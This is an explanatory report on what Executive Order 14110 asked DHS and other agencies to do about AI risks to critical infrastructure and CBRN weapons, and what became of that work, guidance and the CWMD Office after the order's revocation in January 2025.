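# US homeland security work on AI risk after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

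## What did Executive Order 14110 ask homeland security agencies to find out about AI?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects ranging from visas for engineers to the use of AI in health care. In the part on security, Biden asked agencies, mainly the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to find out whether AI could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and whether it could endanger critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and banking whose failure would seriously harm the country. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

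By the time the order was revoked, the agencies had finished much, but not all, of the work. Which tasks the revocation could stop depends on who had to do each one, when it was due, and whether the order required it once or every year.

### Executive orders and the agencies

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, mostly to executive branch agencies. It can have the force of law, but only where Article II of the Constitution or a statute already gives the President the necessary power (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). A new President can generally revoke a predecessor's orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule on what federal contractors must tell their workers about joining unions. The first President Bush ordered the rule in 1992, and new Presidents reversed the policy in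 1993, 2001 and 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

An executive order cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so Section 13 of Executive Order 14110 made every task subject to applicable law and available funds. An agency could therefore fail to finish a task for lack of money while the order was in force. It could also continue a task after the revocation if a statute allowed the work and the budget covered it.

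Congress created DHS through the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and its responsibilities range from border control to disaster relief. Two of its components did most of its work on AI risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which got its present name and duties from a 2018 law, coordinates the national effort to protect critical infrastructure. Private companies own much of that infrastructure, so much of CISA's work is advisory. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (the CWMD Office) works to prevent and detect attacks with CBRN weapons.

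CISA shares responsibility for critical infrastructure with other federal agencies. Federal policy divides that infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, dams, financial services, and food and agriculture, and assigns each at least one lead agency, called a sector risk management agency. The nine lead agencies are the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense, Energy, the Treasury, Transportation, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the General Services Administration. Each is the everyday federal contact for companies in its sector, according to *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress.

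Executive Order 14110 did not create any of these bodies. A defense law that Congress enacted in January 2021 already required the sector agencies to assess risks to their sectors. The order added an instruction to look at AI in particular and set a deadline.

### The infrastructure tasks

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) put most of its security tasks in section 4, including two for departments other than Homeland Security. Section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy 270 days to develop and, as funds allowed, carry out a plan for tools and testbeds that could show whether AI models produce outputs posing nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. Section 4.2(a) told the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government "on an ongoing basis" about their training, security and safety tests. The order defined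 these models by computing power until Commerce set its own criteria.

Section 4.3 dealt with critical infrastructure. Its first task, in 4.3(a)(i), required sector risk management agencies, and every other agency with relevant regulatory authority over infrastructure, to assess the risks that AI posed in their sectors. Each agency had to send its assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 90 days, and at least annually after that. The assessments had to cover ways in which deploying AI might make systems more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks, and to consider remedies. CISA's director had a coordinating role, to ensure that risks crossing sectors were considered. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Biden only encouraged them to contribute.

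Section 4.3(a)(ii) of the order required the Treasury to publish, within 150 days, a report on how financial institutions can manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI.

Section 4.3(a)(iii) gave DHS 180 days to work the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. These guidelines would also be voluntary, at least at first. Section 4.3(a)(iv) gave the President's national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget 240 days after the guidelines were completed to coordinate steps toward making all or suitable parts of them mandatory. It was the only part of section 4.3 meant to turn advice to industry into requirements. DHS dated its guidelines 26 April 2024, so the deadline fell around 22 December 2024, four weeks before the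 change of President.

Section 4.3(a)(v) required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up the AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee of experts from companies, universities and government. The board would advise the Secretary and the wider infrastructure community on security, resilience and the response to incidents involving AI. The order set no deadline for creating the board and no end date for it.

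The last infrastructure task was to use AI for defense. Section 4.3(b) gave DHS and the Department of Defense 180 days each to complete a pilot project using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software, and 270 days to report the results to the national security adviser. The Department of Defense was responsible for national security systems, and DHS for all other government systems.

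Section 11(d) also gave DHS 270 days to plan how to encourage other countries to adopt the infrastructure guidelines. DHS had 180 days after completing the plan to report to the President on priority actions against cross-border risks.

### The weapons tasks

Section 4.4 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons." Under 4.4(a)(i), DHS had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce such weapons and how AI might help counter them. The department had to consult the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academics and outside model evaluators as appropriate. Its report to the President had to identify which types of AI model might present CBRN risks and make recommendations on regulating or overseeing their training, deployment, publication and use.

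Section 4.4(a)(ii) called for a second study. It gave the Department of Defense 120 days to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit that advises the government. The study would examine how AI can increase biosecurity risks, how AI can reduce them, and what this means for the biological data that the government holds or funds. The order set no deadline for the study itself. The National Academies later described a somewhat narrower scope, focused specifically on transmissible biological threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics.

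The remaining task for DHS concerned gene synthesis, the business of making DNA and other nucleic acids to order. Screening means checking the ordered sequence, and the customer, for signs that someone is trying to obtain something dangerous. Section 4.4(b) built a policy on this in stages:

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen.
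- Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that follow it.
- Over the same 180 days, DHS had to develop a way of evaluating and stress testing the screening, in other words of finding out whether it catches what it should.
- After that DHS owed an annual report on the results to the national security adviser, the science office and the White House office for pandemic preparedness.

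### One-off tasks and recurring duties

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and two other Stanford groups kept a line-by-line tracker of the order, sorting its requirements into time-boxed, open-ended and ongoing. To judge the effect of a revocation, it is enough to separate tasks that an agency could finish from duties that it had to keep performing.

After the order was revoked, the CBRN evaluation that DHS had sent the President remained available to anyone who kept a copy, although it could go out of date and nobody had to act on it. Revocation does more damage to a yearly duty, because much of its value lies in the next round. Without the order, an agency has to produce that round only if another law requires it, though it may choose to continue.

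Some of the order's deadlines marked the start of continuing work. Stanford HAI's tracker listed the developer reporting rule as a time-boxed requirement because Commerce had 90 days to act, but it also noted that full implementation would need continuing collection of information. The sector assessments were first due in January 2024 and had no final deadline. The advisory board, once set up, was also a continuing arrangement.

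Some one-off tasks were vulnerable for another reason. Their deadlines were counted from the date an agency completed an earlier task. As a result, the rules that were to follow the guidelines and the stress-testing framework that was to follow the screening framework were due in the order's last three months. The report that was to follow the international plan was not due until late January 2025, just after the revocation.

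### Where the work stood on 19 January 2025

Much of the evidence that agencies carried out the order comes from the administration itself. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported in January that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) reported in April that they had completed all the actions due within 180 days, and the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported in October that they had completed more than a hundred actions due in the first year.

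Stanford HAI used a stricter test, counting a task as implemented only if it found sufficient public evidence apart from the White House fact sheets. It therefore still listed developer reporting as "in progress" in mid-2024, though the White House had declared it done.

The evidence is stronger for the main DHS products. GAO examined all 17 first-round sector assessments (the elections subsector submitted its own) and confirmed that they were submitted as required, though it found gaps in every one. DHS released the guidelines on 29 April 2024 and announced the CBRN report the same day (DHS, 2024), but according to MeriTalk, the full report did not become public until 21 June.

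The calendar dates below count from the signing of the order or from the completion of the earlier step.

| Section and task | Responsible | Deadline | Recipient | Type | State on 19 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(b) AI testing tools and testbeds | Energy | 270 days (July 2024) | None named | One-off plan, continuing use | Delivered; tools in use |
| 4.2(a) Developer reporting | Commerce | 90 days (January 2024), then ongoing | Federal government | Recurring | Partly delivered; reporting begun, quarterly rule proposed but not final |
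| 4.3(a)(i) Sector risk assessments | Sector risk management agencies and regulators, with CISA | 90 days (January 2024), then at least annually | Secretary of Homeland Security | Recurring | First round delivered; second due later, by end of January 2025 |
| 4.3(a)(ii) Report on AI cybersecurity in finance | Treasury | 150 days (March 2024) | The public | One-off | Delivered |
| 4.3(a)(iii) Infrastructure guidelines | DHS | 180 days (April 2024) | Owners and operators | One-off | Delivered |
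| 4.3(a)(iv) Steps to make the guidelines mandatory | National security adviser and budget director | 240 days after the guidelines (December 2024) | None named | One-off | Deadline past; no public record of completion |
| 4.3(a)(v) AI Safety and Security Board | DHS | None | Secretary and infrastructure community | Recurring | Delivered; three meetings by October 2024 |
| 4.3(b) Pilots of AI for finding software flaws | DHS and Defense | 180 days (April 2024); report at 270 days (July 2024) | National security adviser | One-off | Delivered, by the White House's account |
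| 4.4(a)(i) CBRN evaluation and report | DHS | 180 days (April 2024) | President | One-off | Delivered |
| 4.4(a)(ii) National Academies study | Defense | Contract within 120 days (February 2024); no date for the study | Defense Secretary, three White House officials and the head of the federal data officers' council | One-off | Partly delivered; study under way but unpublished |
| 4.4(b)(iv)(A) Framework for stress testing gene synthesis screening | DHS | 180 days after the screening framework (October 2024) | None named | One-off | Partly delivered; initial framework only |
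| 4.4(b)(iv)(B) Report on the stress tests | DHS | Annually, after the framework | Three White House officials | Recurring | Due later |
| 11(d)(i) International plan | DHS, with State | 270 days (July 2024) | None named | One-off | Delivered |
| 11(d)(ii) Report on cross-border risks | DHS | 180 days after the plan (January 2025) | President | One-off | Due later |

The entry for making the guidelines mandatory is the least certain because that task was due after the White House's October 2024 review, so the claim of a clean first-year record does not cover it. The stress-testing entry is a judgment call because the White House counted the task as complete but described the product as "an initial framework with principles" for future evaluation, which falls short of a working test program.

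Several of the other gaps are due to timing. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced the release of the National Academies study in March 2025. The second sector assessments were due within two weeks of the revocation. The White House had promised in October 2024 to deliver the cross-border report in 90 days, so it was also due in late January.

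## What did the revocation cancel, and which guidance was withdrawn?

The revocation cancelled instructions to agencies but left in place the documents they had already written. Three days later, President Trump signed a second order directing agencies to review that work and undo whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. Neither DHS nor CISA is known to have formally rescinded its guidance on AI and critical infrastructure as a result. CISA archived one older planning document in 2025, and in June 2026 Trump rescinded a separate national security memorandum on AI. Government web pages still listed most of the other documents at some point in 2025, but their status after that is unconfirmed.

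### The order of 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a White House document sent to Congress that March, contains the full text and lists the AI order as the 59th item. The opening statement of purpose covers diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but does not mention AI. Trump told agency heads to take only one immediate step, which was to end diversity, equity and inclusion work. The directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council had to review all actions taken under the 78 documents and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

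The revocation cancelled the President's instructions for homeland security tasks that were unfinished or recurring. The President no longer required sector risk management agencies to assess AI every year, Commerce to collect reports from AI developers, or DHS to report to the White House on gene synthesis screening and cross-border risks.

The revocation on 20 January also ended the instruction to work toward making the April 2024 infrastructure guidelines mandatory. This was probably the largest legal change for the companies that run infrastructure, although no such rules were yet in force. Regulators with their own powers from Congress could still write AI requirements for their industries.

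### The review ordered on 23 January

Executive Order 14148 gave DHS no specific directions about its AI guidance. Those came in Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January and the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. Section 5(a), reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, set up a review in stages:

- Three White House officials (the assistant for science and technology, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) had to review immediately all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Executive Order 14110, together with the agency heads they thought relevant.
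- They then had to identify any actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy.
- For each action identified, the agency head had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law."
- If an agency could not finish that immediately, it had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

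The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This standard was so loose that officials could have withdrawn the infrastructure guidelines as an obstacle to AI adoption or kept them on national security grounds. Trump set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results, so a document that stayed online might have passed the review or might never have been reviewed.

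Section 5(b) of Executive Order 14179 gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise, as necessary, two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, M-24-10 and M-24-18. The order did not name any DHS or CISA document for revision.

The order required agencies to act only on measures that the review identified as conflicting with the new policy. Some later accounts make it sound broader. For example, a photo caption in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an order to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models.

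Trump gave his reasons in the order's first section: American AI systems had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas," and existing policies were acting as barriers to innovation. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes a White House fact sheet from the same day that criticized Biden's approach as overly restrictive and harmful to innovation. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, published by the law firm Wiley before the second order appeared, suggested that Trump's two first-term orders on AI might be a good guide to what he would do. Those orders promoted US leadership, technical standards and "trustworthy" AI in government.

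The argument about barriers is somewhat persuasive against the developer reporting requirement, which was compulsory, and against the plan to make the infrastructure guidelines mandatory. It is much weaker against the guidelines themselves, which companies could ignore. That may be part of why agencies had little reason to withdraw them, but no official has publicly explained the decision.

### The notice to Congress and the limits of a revocation

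On 17 March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to report that he had revoked Executive Order 14110. He reported this because the order had amended Executive Order 13694, in which President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in April 2015, and the laws on emergency powers require the President to keep Congress informed. Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order used those powers to propose reporting rules for cloud computing companies whose foreign customers train large AI models. Trump confirmed in the letter that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect." He did not discuss the DHS work or say what the review of agency actions had found.

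The emergency outlasted the revocation, and so, more importantly, did the statutes. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is part of the same January 2021 defense law that requires the sector risk assessments, and only Congress can repeal either. Trump's Executive Order 14179 takes its definition of AI from the 2020 act. The laws that give DHS and CISA their general duties also stayed as they were.

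Completed reports had no legal force for the revocation to remove, and agreements with outside bodies, such as the one for the National Academies study, were separate from the order. The infrastructure guidelines and similar documents were more vulnerable because an agency can withdraw its own guidance at any time, but it has to do so itself. The wording of Executive Order 14179 supports this reading. It directs agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind particular actions, which would be unnecessary if the revocation had automatically ended everything done under Biden's order.

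The revocation also did not affect other presidential documents. Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on building infrastructure for AI, six days before leaving office. It was not among the 78 items revoked, and it remained in force until Trump revoked it by name on 23 July 2025, according to the U.S. Code.

### The national security memorandum, NSM-25

The most important of these separate documents was National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). It set policy on using AI for national security and on making it safe and trustworthy. Its addressees included the Secretary of Homeland Security. Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 had called for such a memorandum, but Biden signed it himself on 24 October 2024, and revoking the order did not revoke it.

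Before the inauguration, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, noted that Trump could rescind NSM-25 on his first day, but also that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations and that parts of the memorandum fitted his first-term approach. Trump did not rescind it that day. In section 3(c) of Executive Order 14148, he told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years and recommend within 45 days, by early March 2025, which to rescind. The administration later paused National Security Memorandum 22, on critical infrastructure. NSM-25 formally remained in force for more than sixteen months after the change of President, though this does not show how closely agencies followed it.

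On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance," which presumably includes the framework on AI governance that accompanied NSM-25. The rescission took effect at once, but the new policy on governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, in early September. Until then, the old framework was gone and its successor might not yet exist.

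NSPM-11 is mostly about how the military and intelligence agencies buy, use and secure AI. Trump directed them to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system they depend on. DHS has a supporting role. The Secretary helps coordinate a strategy on basic AI security practices, which defense and intelligence officials lead. The Secretary also helps coordinate the creation of a reserve of outside AI experts. The unclassified text contains nothing on the use of AI to make CBRN weapons. Trump called for a classified annex within 90 days.

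The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gave two main reasons for the change. It said that NSM-25 was outdated and had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates," and that it had left the military dangerously dependent on single vendors. It cited no provision of NSM-25 to support either claim.

Four days after the signing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays only lip service to constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy law. Trump forbade national security agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance and made commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. But these provisions largely repeat what the law already required, so EPIC's criticism of the text has merit. How much protection was lost depends on the governance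 policy, which had not appeared when EPIC wrote.

Others were less hostile. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, former defense official Michael Horowitz described the new memorandum as all about trust. Klare saw the memorandum and the executive order on AI security that Trump had signed a few days earlier as a turn toward caution, after a period in which companies were relatively free to do as they chose. On that view, the June 2026 measures partly changed the course set by the January 2025 revocation.

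### What happened to the DHS and CISA guidance

The end of NSM-25 is easy to establish because a signed document records it. Guidance on a website is harder to track, since it can disappear without any announcement or stay up for years after the agency has stopped using it. Most of the evidence for the DHS and CISA documents comes from CISA's announcements and from dated copies of two CISA web pages, *Artificial Intelligence* and *Partner AI Publications*. Each copy shows what CISA was listing on one day, but not whether a linked page on the DHS website still worked or what either agency did afterwards.

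| Document | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DHS infrastructure guidelines, April 2024 | No known rescission; present state unconfirmed | Listed on CISA's main AI page on 22 February 2025 |
| DHS roles and responsibilities framework, November 2024 | No known rescission; listed on a page without upkeep | Listed on CISA's partner publications page on 21 September 2025 |
| CISA playbook on sharing AI incident information, January 2025 | Announcement left online; no known update | CISA's alert carried no withdrawal notice on 16 September 2025 |
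| CISA AI roadmap, 2023–2024 | Archived | File marked "ARCHIVE" in an April 2025 folder |
| DHS web pages on AI and CBRN threats | Unknown | DHS directed readers to them on 29 April 2024 |

Other agencies did take guidance down. The law firm Cooley reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Labor removed AI documents from their websites in early 2025, including the commission's May 2023 technical assistance on AI, which disappeared after Andrea Lucas became acting chair. Cooley advised employers that the underlying federal laws still applied. Since lawyers noticed these removals, the lack of similar reports about DHS is some evidence that it made no formal withdrawal. The evidence is fairly weak, because employment lawyers have many clients affected by the commission's guidance and probably watch its website more closely than anyone watches DHS's.

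**The April 2024 guidelines** were the only document in the table, apart from the CBRN material, that Executive Order 14110 had specifically required, so they fell within the review that Trump ordered. DHS sorted the risks to infrastructure into three groups: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how an organization designs or runs its AI. Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* gives examples of the second and third. An attacker might manipulate an AI system's data, interrupt its service, or copy its model ("model extraction"). A company might rely too heavily on an AI tool, maintain it inconsistently, or use one that is brittle, meaning that it fails when conditions change.

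The recommended response followed the four functions in the AI Risk Management Framework, which are to govern, map, measure and manage. This means making someone responsible for AI risk, finding out where the organization uses AI, tracking what could go wrong, and acting on the most serious problems. CISA led the writing. In the DHS announcement, Jen Easterly, its director at the time, called the result the agency's first analysis of AI risks across all the infrastructure sectors.

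CISA was still listing the guidelines a month after Executive Order 14179. They do not appear on the September 2025 copy of its partner publications page, but the earlier listing was on a different page, so their absence does not suggest that they were removed. No replacement is known. DHS most likely left the guidelines as they were, though that is hard to distinguish from abandoning them.

In November 2024, DHS published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure with the AI Safety and Security Board, which endorsed it. The earlier guidelines had been written for infrastructure owners and operators. The framework was also voluntary, but it divided responsibility more widely. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. A water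 utility that buys an AI tool cannot inspect the training of the underlying model or secure the data center that runs it, so it makes sense to give AI developers and cloud providers their own guidance. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, considered the framework more targeted and practical than earlier federal guidance.

CISA's partner publications page still listed the framework eight months after the revocation. It also listed Biden's executive order as a key White House publication, with no note that Trump had revoked it, and included an invitation to see the full scope of AI actions by the Biden-Harris administration. If CISA had deliberately decided to keep the framework, it would presumably have corrected the entries around it. Nobody appears to have edited the page since the change of President, so the listing is better evidence of neglect than of support.

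In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, CISA released its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily tell CISA about incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, what protections apply to that information, and what CISA will do with it. About 150 specialists contributed by working through imagined incidents in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

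In its press release, CISA linked the playbook to its own AI roadmap and the partnership's priorities for 2024, and did not mention Executive Order 14110. Executive Order 14179 covered only actions taken under Biden's order, so the playbook may have fallen outside the review. A list of publications from CISA included the playbook two days after the revocation. CISA's alert announcing the playbook was still online in September 2025, with no notice of archiving or withdrawal.

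CISA called the playbook a "living document," and Easterly promised regular updates, but no updated edition is known. The lack of an update matters more for the playbook than for a general statement of principles, because instructions for reporting an incident depend on current contacts and procedures. CISA and the National Security Agency still publish AI security guidance, most recently in October 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

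CISA visibly retired only one document, the roadmap for its own work on AI. The roadmap covered the use of AI for cyber defense, the protection of AI systems, and the malicious use of AI against infrastructure. CISA's main AI page still presented it as current on 22 February 2025. CISA (2025) then stored a copy, marked as an archive, in a website folder for that April. The timing fits the review of Biden-era actions, but it fits routine expiry at least as well, since the roadmap was for 2023 and 2024. CISA attached no reason to the file, and archiving the roadmap this way keeps it available to the public.

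**The DHS pages on AI and CBRN.** Least is known about what happened to these pages. When DHS announced the CBRN report in April 2024, it sent readers to a fact sheet on reducing the risks where AI and CBRN threats meet, and to a general page called "Artificial Intelligence at DHS." No known report shows that DHS deleted, archived or rewrote either page after the revocation, or confirms that it kept them.

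## What became of the CBRN threat report and the office that wrote it?

DHS finished its report on AI and CBRN threats almost nine months before the revocation, so the revocation did not cancel any work on it. No agency is known to have carried out the report's recommendations as a program, and neither Biden nor Trump is known to have ordered an update. The CWMD Office, which wrote the report, closed in spring 2026, when Congress divided its work and money among seven other parts of DHS. Congress did this at the administration's request in an annual spending law, fifteen months after the revocation and independently of it.

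### What the office concluded

The 24-page report became public in June 2024, two months after the White House received it. According to MeriTalk, the CWMD Office consulted the groups that Biden's order named, including private AI laboratories, as well as AI and weapons specialists. Mary Ellen Callahan led the office as assistant secretary from 2023 to 2025. In an interview for FedScoop's *DHS official*, she said that her staff had also spoken to think tanks and all the major model developers, and that people broadly supported controls on sensitive data.

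Biden had asked about all four kinds of weapon, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Nover quotes Callahan's reasons: AI had advanced further in chemistry and biology, and some models had already absorbed information from those fields. The Department of Energy was also preparing a separate, classified report on nuclear threats. The office therefore focused on the risks it expected soonest, without judging nuclear weapons to be less important.

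The report's central finding was that publicly available AI tools could make it easier for people to find information about chemical and biological weapons. The office wrote that AI "may lead to significant changes in the landscape of threats" over time, as quoted in Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). It still considered laboratory access a hurdle, but worried that laboratories that customers operate remotely could weaken that protection.

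Axios' *DHS* (2024) also reports the caveat that some chemical and biological models at the time failed often, made things up or relied on data of doubtful validity, though the office expected their accuracy to improve. Callahan told FedScoop in May 2024 that people were comparing ChatGPT to an undergraduate biology student on the user's shoulder, and that a graduate student might come next. She thought it would probably take three to five years, until at least 2027, before AI help on a screen could turn into something physical, and she hoped it would be hard even then.

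The office also warned that known limitations in US biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether or not anyone intended them. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that the country also had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research and development. Several agencies shared the work, which made it harder to exchange information and to regulate.

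Even so, the office did not ask for new powers. Callahan argued that regulation tends to react to past problems, and that the government could do a good deal with export controls, intellectual property law and controls on foreign investment. She made one exception in her interview with Nover, saying she would like to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards back. The legal authority for these CISA security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in 2023.

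Axios treated the report as support for officials who were worried about open models, which anyone can download and modify. But Callahan said that open models were not the focus and that she cared more about what data a model was trained on.

### What a consultation could not show

The office gathered expert opinion rather than running an experiment. To measure how much AI lowers a barrier, researchers would need to give comparable groups the same safe stand-in task, some with an AI model and some without, and compare the results. Even that would capture only part of the problem, because a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

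A consultation can show what well-informed people worry about and where they agree. This one is good evidence that the rules had gaps, since the people consulted worked under them, but much weaker evidence of the size of the threat. The finding that AI lowers barriers is compatible with a tiny increase in risk or a large one, and Callahan described all such attacks as low in probability and high in impact. Those consulted also included AI companies, which knew the models best but had an interest in recommendations that built on their own voluntary commitments, as many of the report's recommendations did.

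The findings describe the models of early 2024. Callahan said the office had tried to cover present and near-term risks, so it never meant the report to be used for long without revision.

### The recommendations

None of the recommendations was binding. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would explore how to put them into practice through existing federal coordination groups and work led by the White House. The office would also build AI into its threat and risk assessments, and into its planning and purchasing for federal, state and local partners.

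The table groups the main recommendations and lists any public evidence of follow-up. "None known" means there is no known public record of action, but internal or classified work may have taken place.

| Recommendation | Known action before 20 January 2025 | Known action since |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases on which AI could train | No criteria; National Academies study of related questions under way | Study published; no DHS criteria known |
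| Check customers more strictly before giving access to high-risk databases, design tools and services | None known | None known |
| Write test questions for language models, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers | No DHS standard known; Commerce Department began voluntary testing | Testing continues at CAISI, in the Commerce Department |
| Create a standard framework for releasing models, with outside testing beforehand and hazard reports afterwards | Commerce proposed a reporting rule but did not finish it | No binding federal framework known |
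| Develop careful release practices for the code and weights of biological and chemical models, and protect weights from theft | None known for these models specifically | None known for these models specifically |
| Give "safe harbor" to people who report hazards | None known | None known |
| Oversee remotely operated laboratories, and have laboratories name a responsible official | None known | None known |
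| Add AI to the national biodefense plan and to three national security memoranda, and agree on common classification rules | None known | None known |
| Share threat information with state and local partners, partly through the AI Safety and Security Board | Board met, but its published framework was about infrastructure | No CBRN product known |
| Train model testers and educate policymakers, scientists and the public | None known | None known |
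| Use AI to detect attacks, trace their source and monitor weapons agreements | Detection work already under way in the CWMD Office | Detection research moved elsewhere in DHS |

The recommendation to use AI for detection has the best record, but the office was already doing this before it wrote the report. Callahan told Nover that her staff used AI to refine the algorithms that identify CBRN threats and to search for signs of a biological threat in the country. This work would probably have continued without the recommendation.

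The office wanted the government to decide in advance which language model answers were too dangerous, because companies were taking different approaches and had uneven access to weapons expertise. Federal model testing did develop, but in the Commerce Department and under voluntary agreements with companies. This testing serves part of the office's purpose, but it does not show that anyone acted on the DHS report.

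Other proposals depended on people outside the office. Only the White House could amend the three memoranda, numbered 15, 16 and 19, which covered biodefense, the security of food and agriculture, and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Safe harbor would have protected people such as a scientist who accidentally created a new hazard and reported it. Callahan thought this promise not to prosecute might need regulation, which her office could not issue alone. The private companies and publishers that own the databases would have been mainly responsible for checking customers.

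The revocation probably explains little of this record. The recommendations were only advice even before 20 January 2025, and most had no visible follow-up in the seven months between publication and the change of President. The revocation did remove the presidential instruction that had made the subject a priority. It may also have discouraged officials from citing a document written for Biden, although no public evidence shows that it did.

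Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary and governance of AI and biology as fragmented and slow. The CWMD Office said much the same in 2024.

An update would have needed a new instruction from the President or a decision by DHS. No public edition after 2024 is known.

### How the office became vulnerable

The government formed the CWMD Office in 2018, during Trump's first term, by combining two existing offices. Little of its money went to AI. The office supplied radiation detectors, trained local responders, and ran BioWatch, a system that monitors the air for biological attacks.

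Congress normally passes one law to authorize an office and another to fund it. The CWMD Office's authorization came up for renewal in 2023, and according to Callahan, the House voted unanimously to renew it. Senator Rand Paul then held up the renewal with what Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* calls small-bore parliamentary maneuvers. The office kept operating because Congress continued to fund it.

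In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, considered closing the office. Talking Points Memo reported that a decision could come soon and that the office, with just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, looked like an easy target. Its authorization had lapsed, which made it legally simpler to close.

DOGE did not fully dismantle the CWMD Office, and the administration still faced a legal obstacle. Section 872 of the Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary move functions between offices. But the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains that since fiscal 2007, DHS has been barred from spending money on reorganizations under that section unless Congress explicitly consents. Congress had already made one exception, in fiscal 2022, so that DHS could move certain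 functions out of the CWMD Office. The administration asked for a much larger exception that would let it dismantle the office completely.

In its budget request for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), DHS proposed cutting the office's funding and positions to zero. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request* (2025) sets out the plan. The office had $409 million in fiscal 2025, and its fiscal 2024 budget covered 286 positions. CISA would receive $238 million for BioWatch, training, and Securing the Cities, a program that helps large cities detect radiological and nuclear threats. The Coast Guard would get $65 million, nearly all of it for research, and the Secretary's office would get $61 million for risk work and biosurveillance. Customs and Border Protection, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Secret Service would share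 a few million dollars.

### Where Congress sent the functions and the money

Congress agreed to the dispersal but sent much of the work to different places. Its appropriators had settled the details by January 2026, but a dispute over immigration enforcement held up the law. DHS had a record shutdown from 14 February to 30 April, according to GovCIO's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. Three days before the shutdown began, a House member introduced a bill to extend the office's authorization. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7512 (119th)* (2026) records only the bill's referral to committee.

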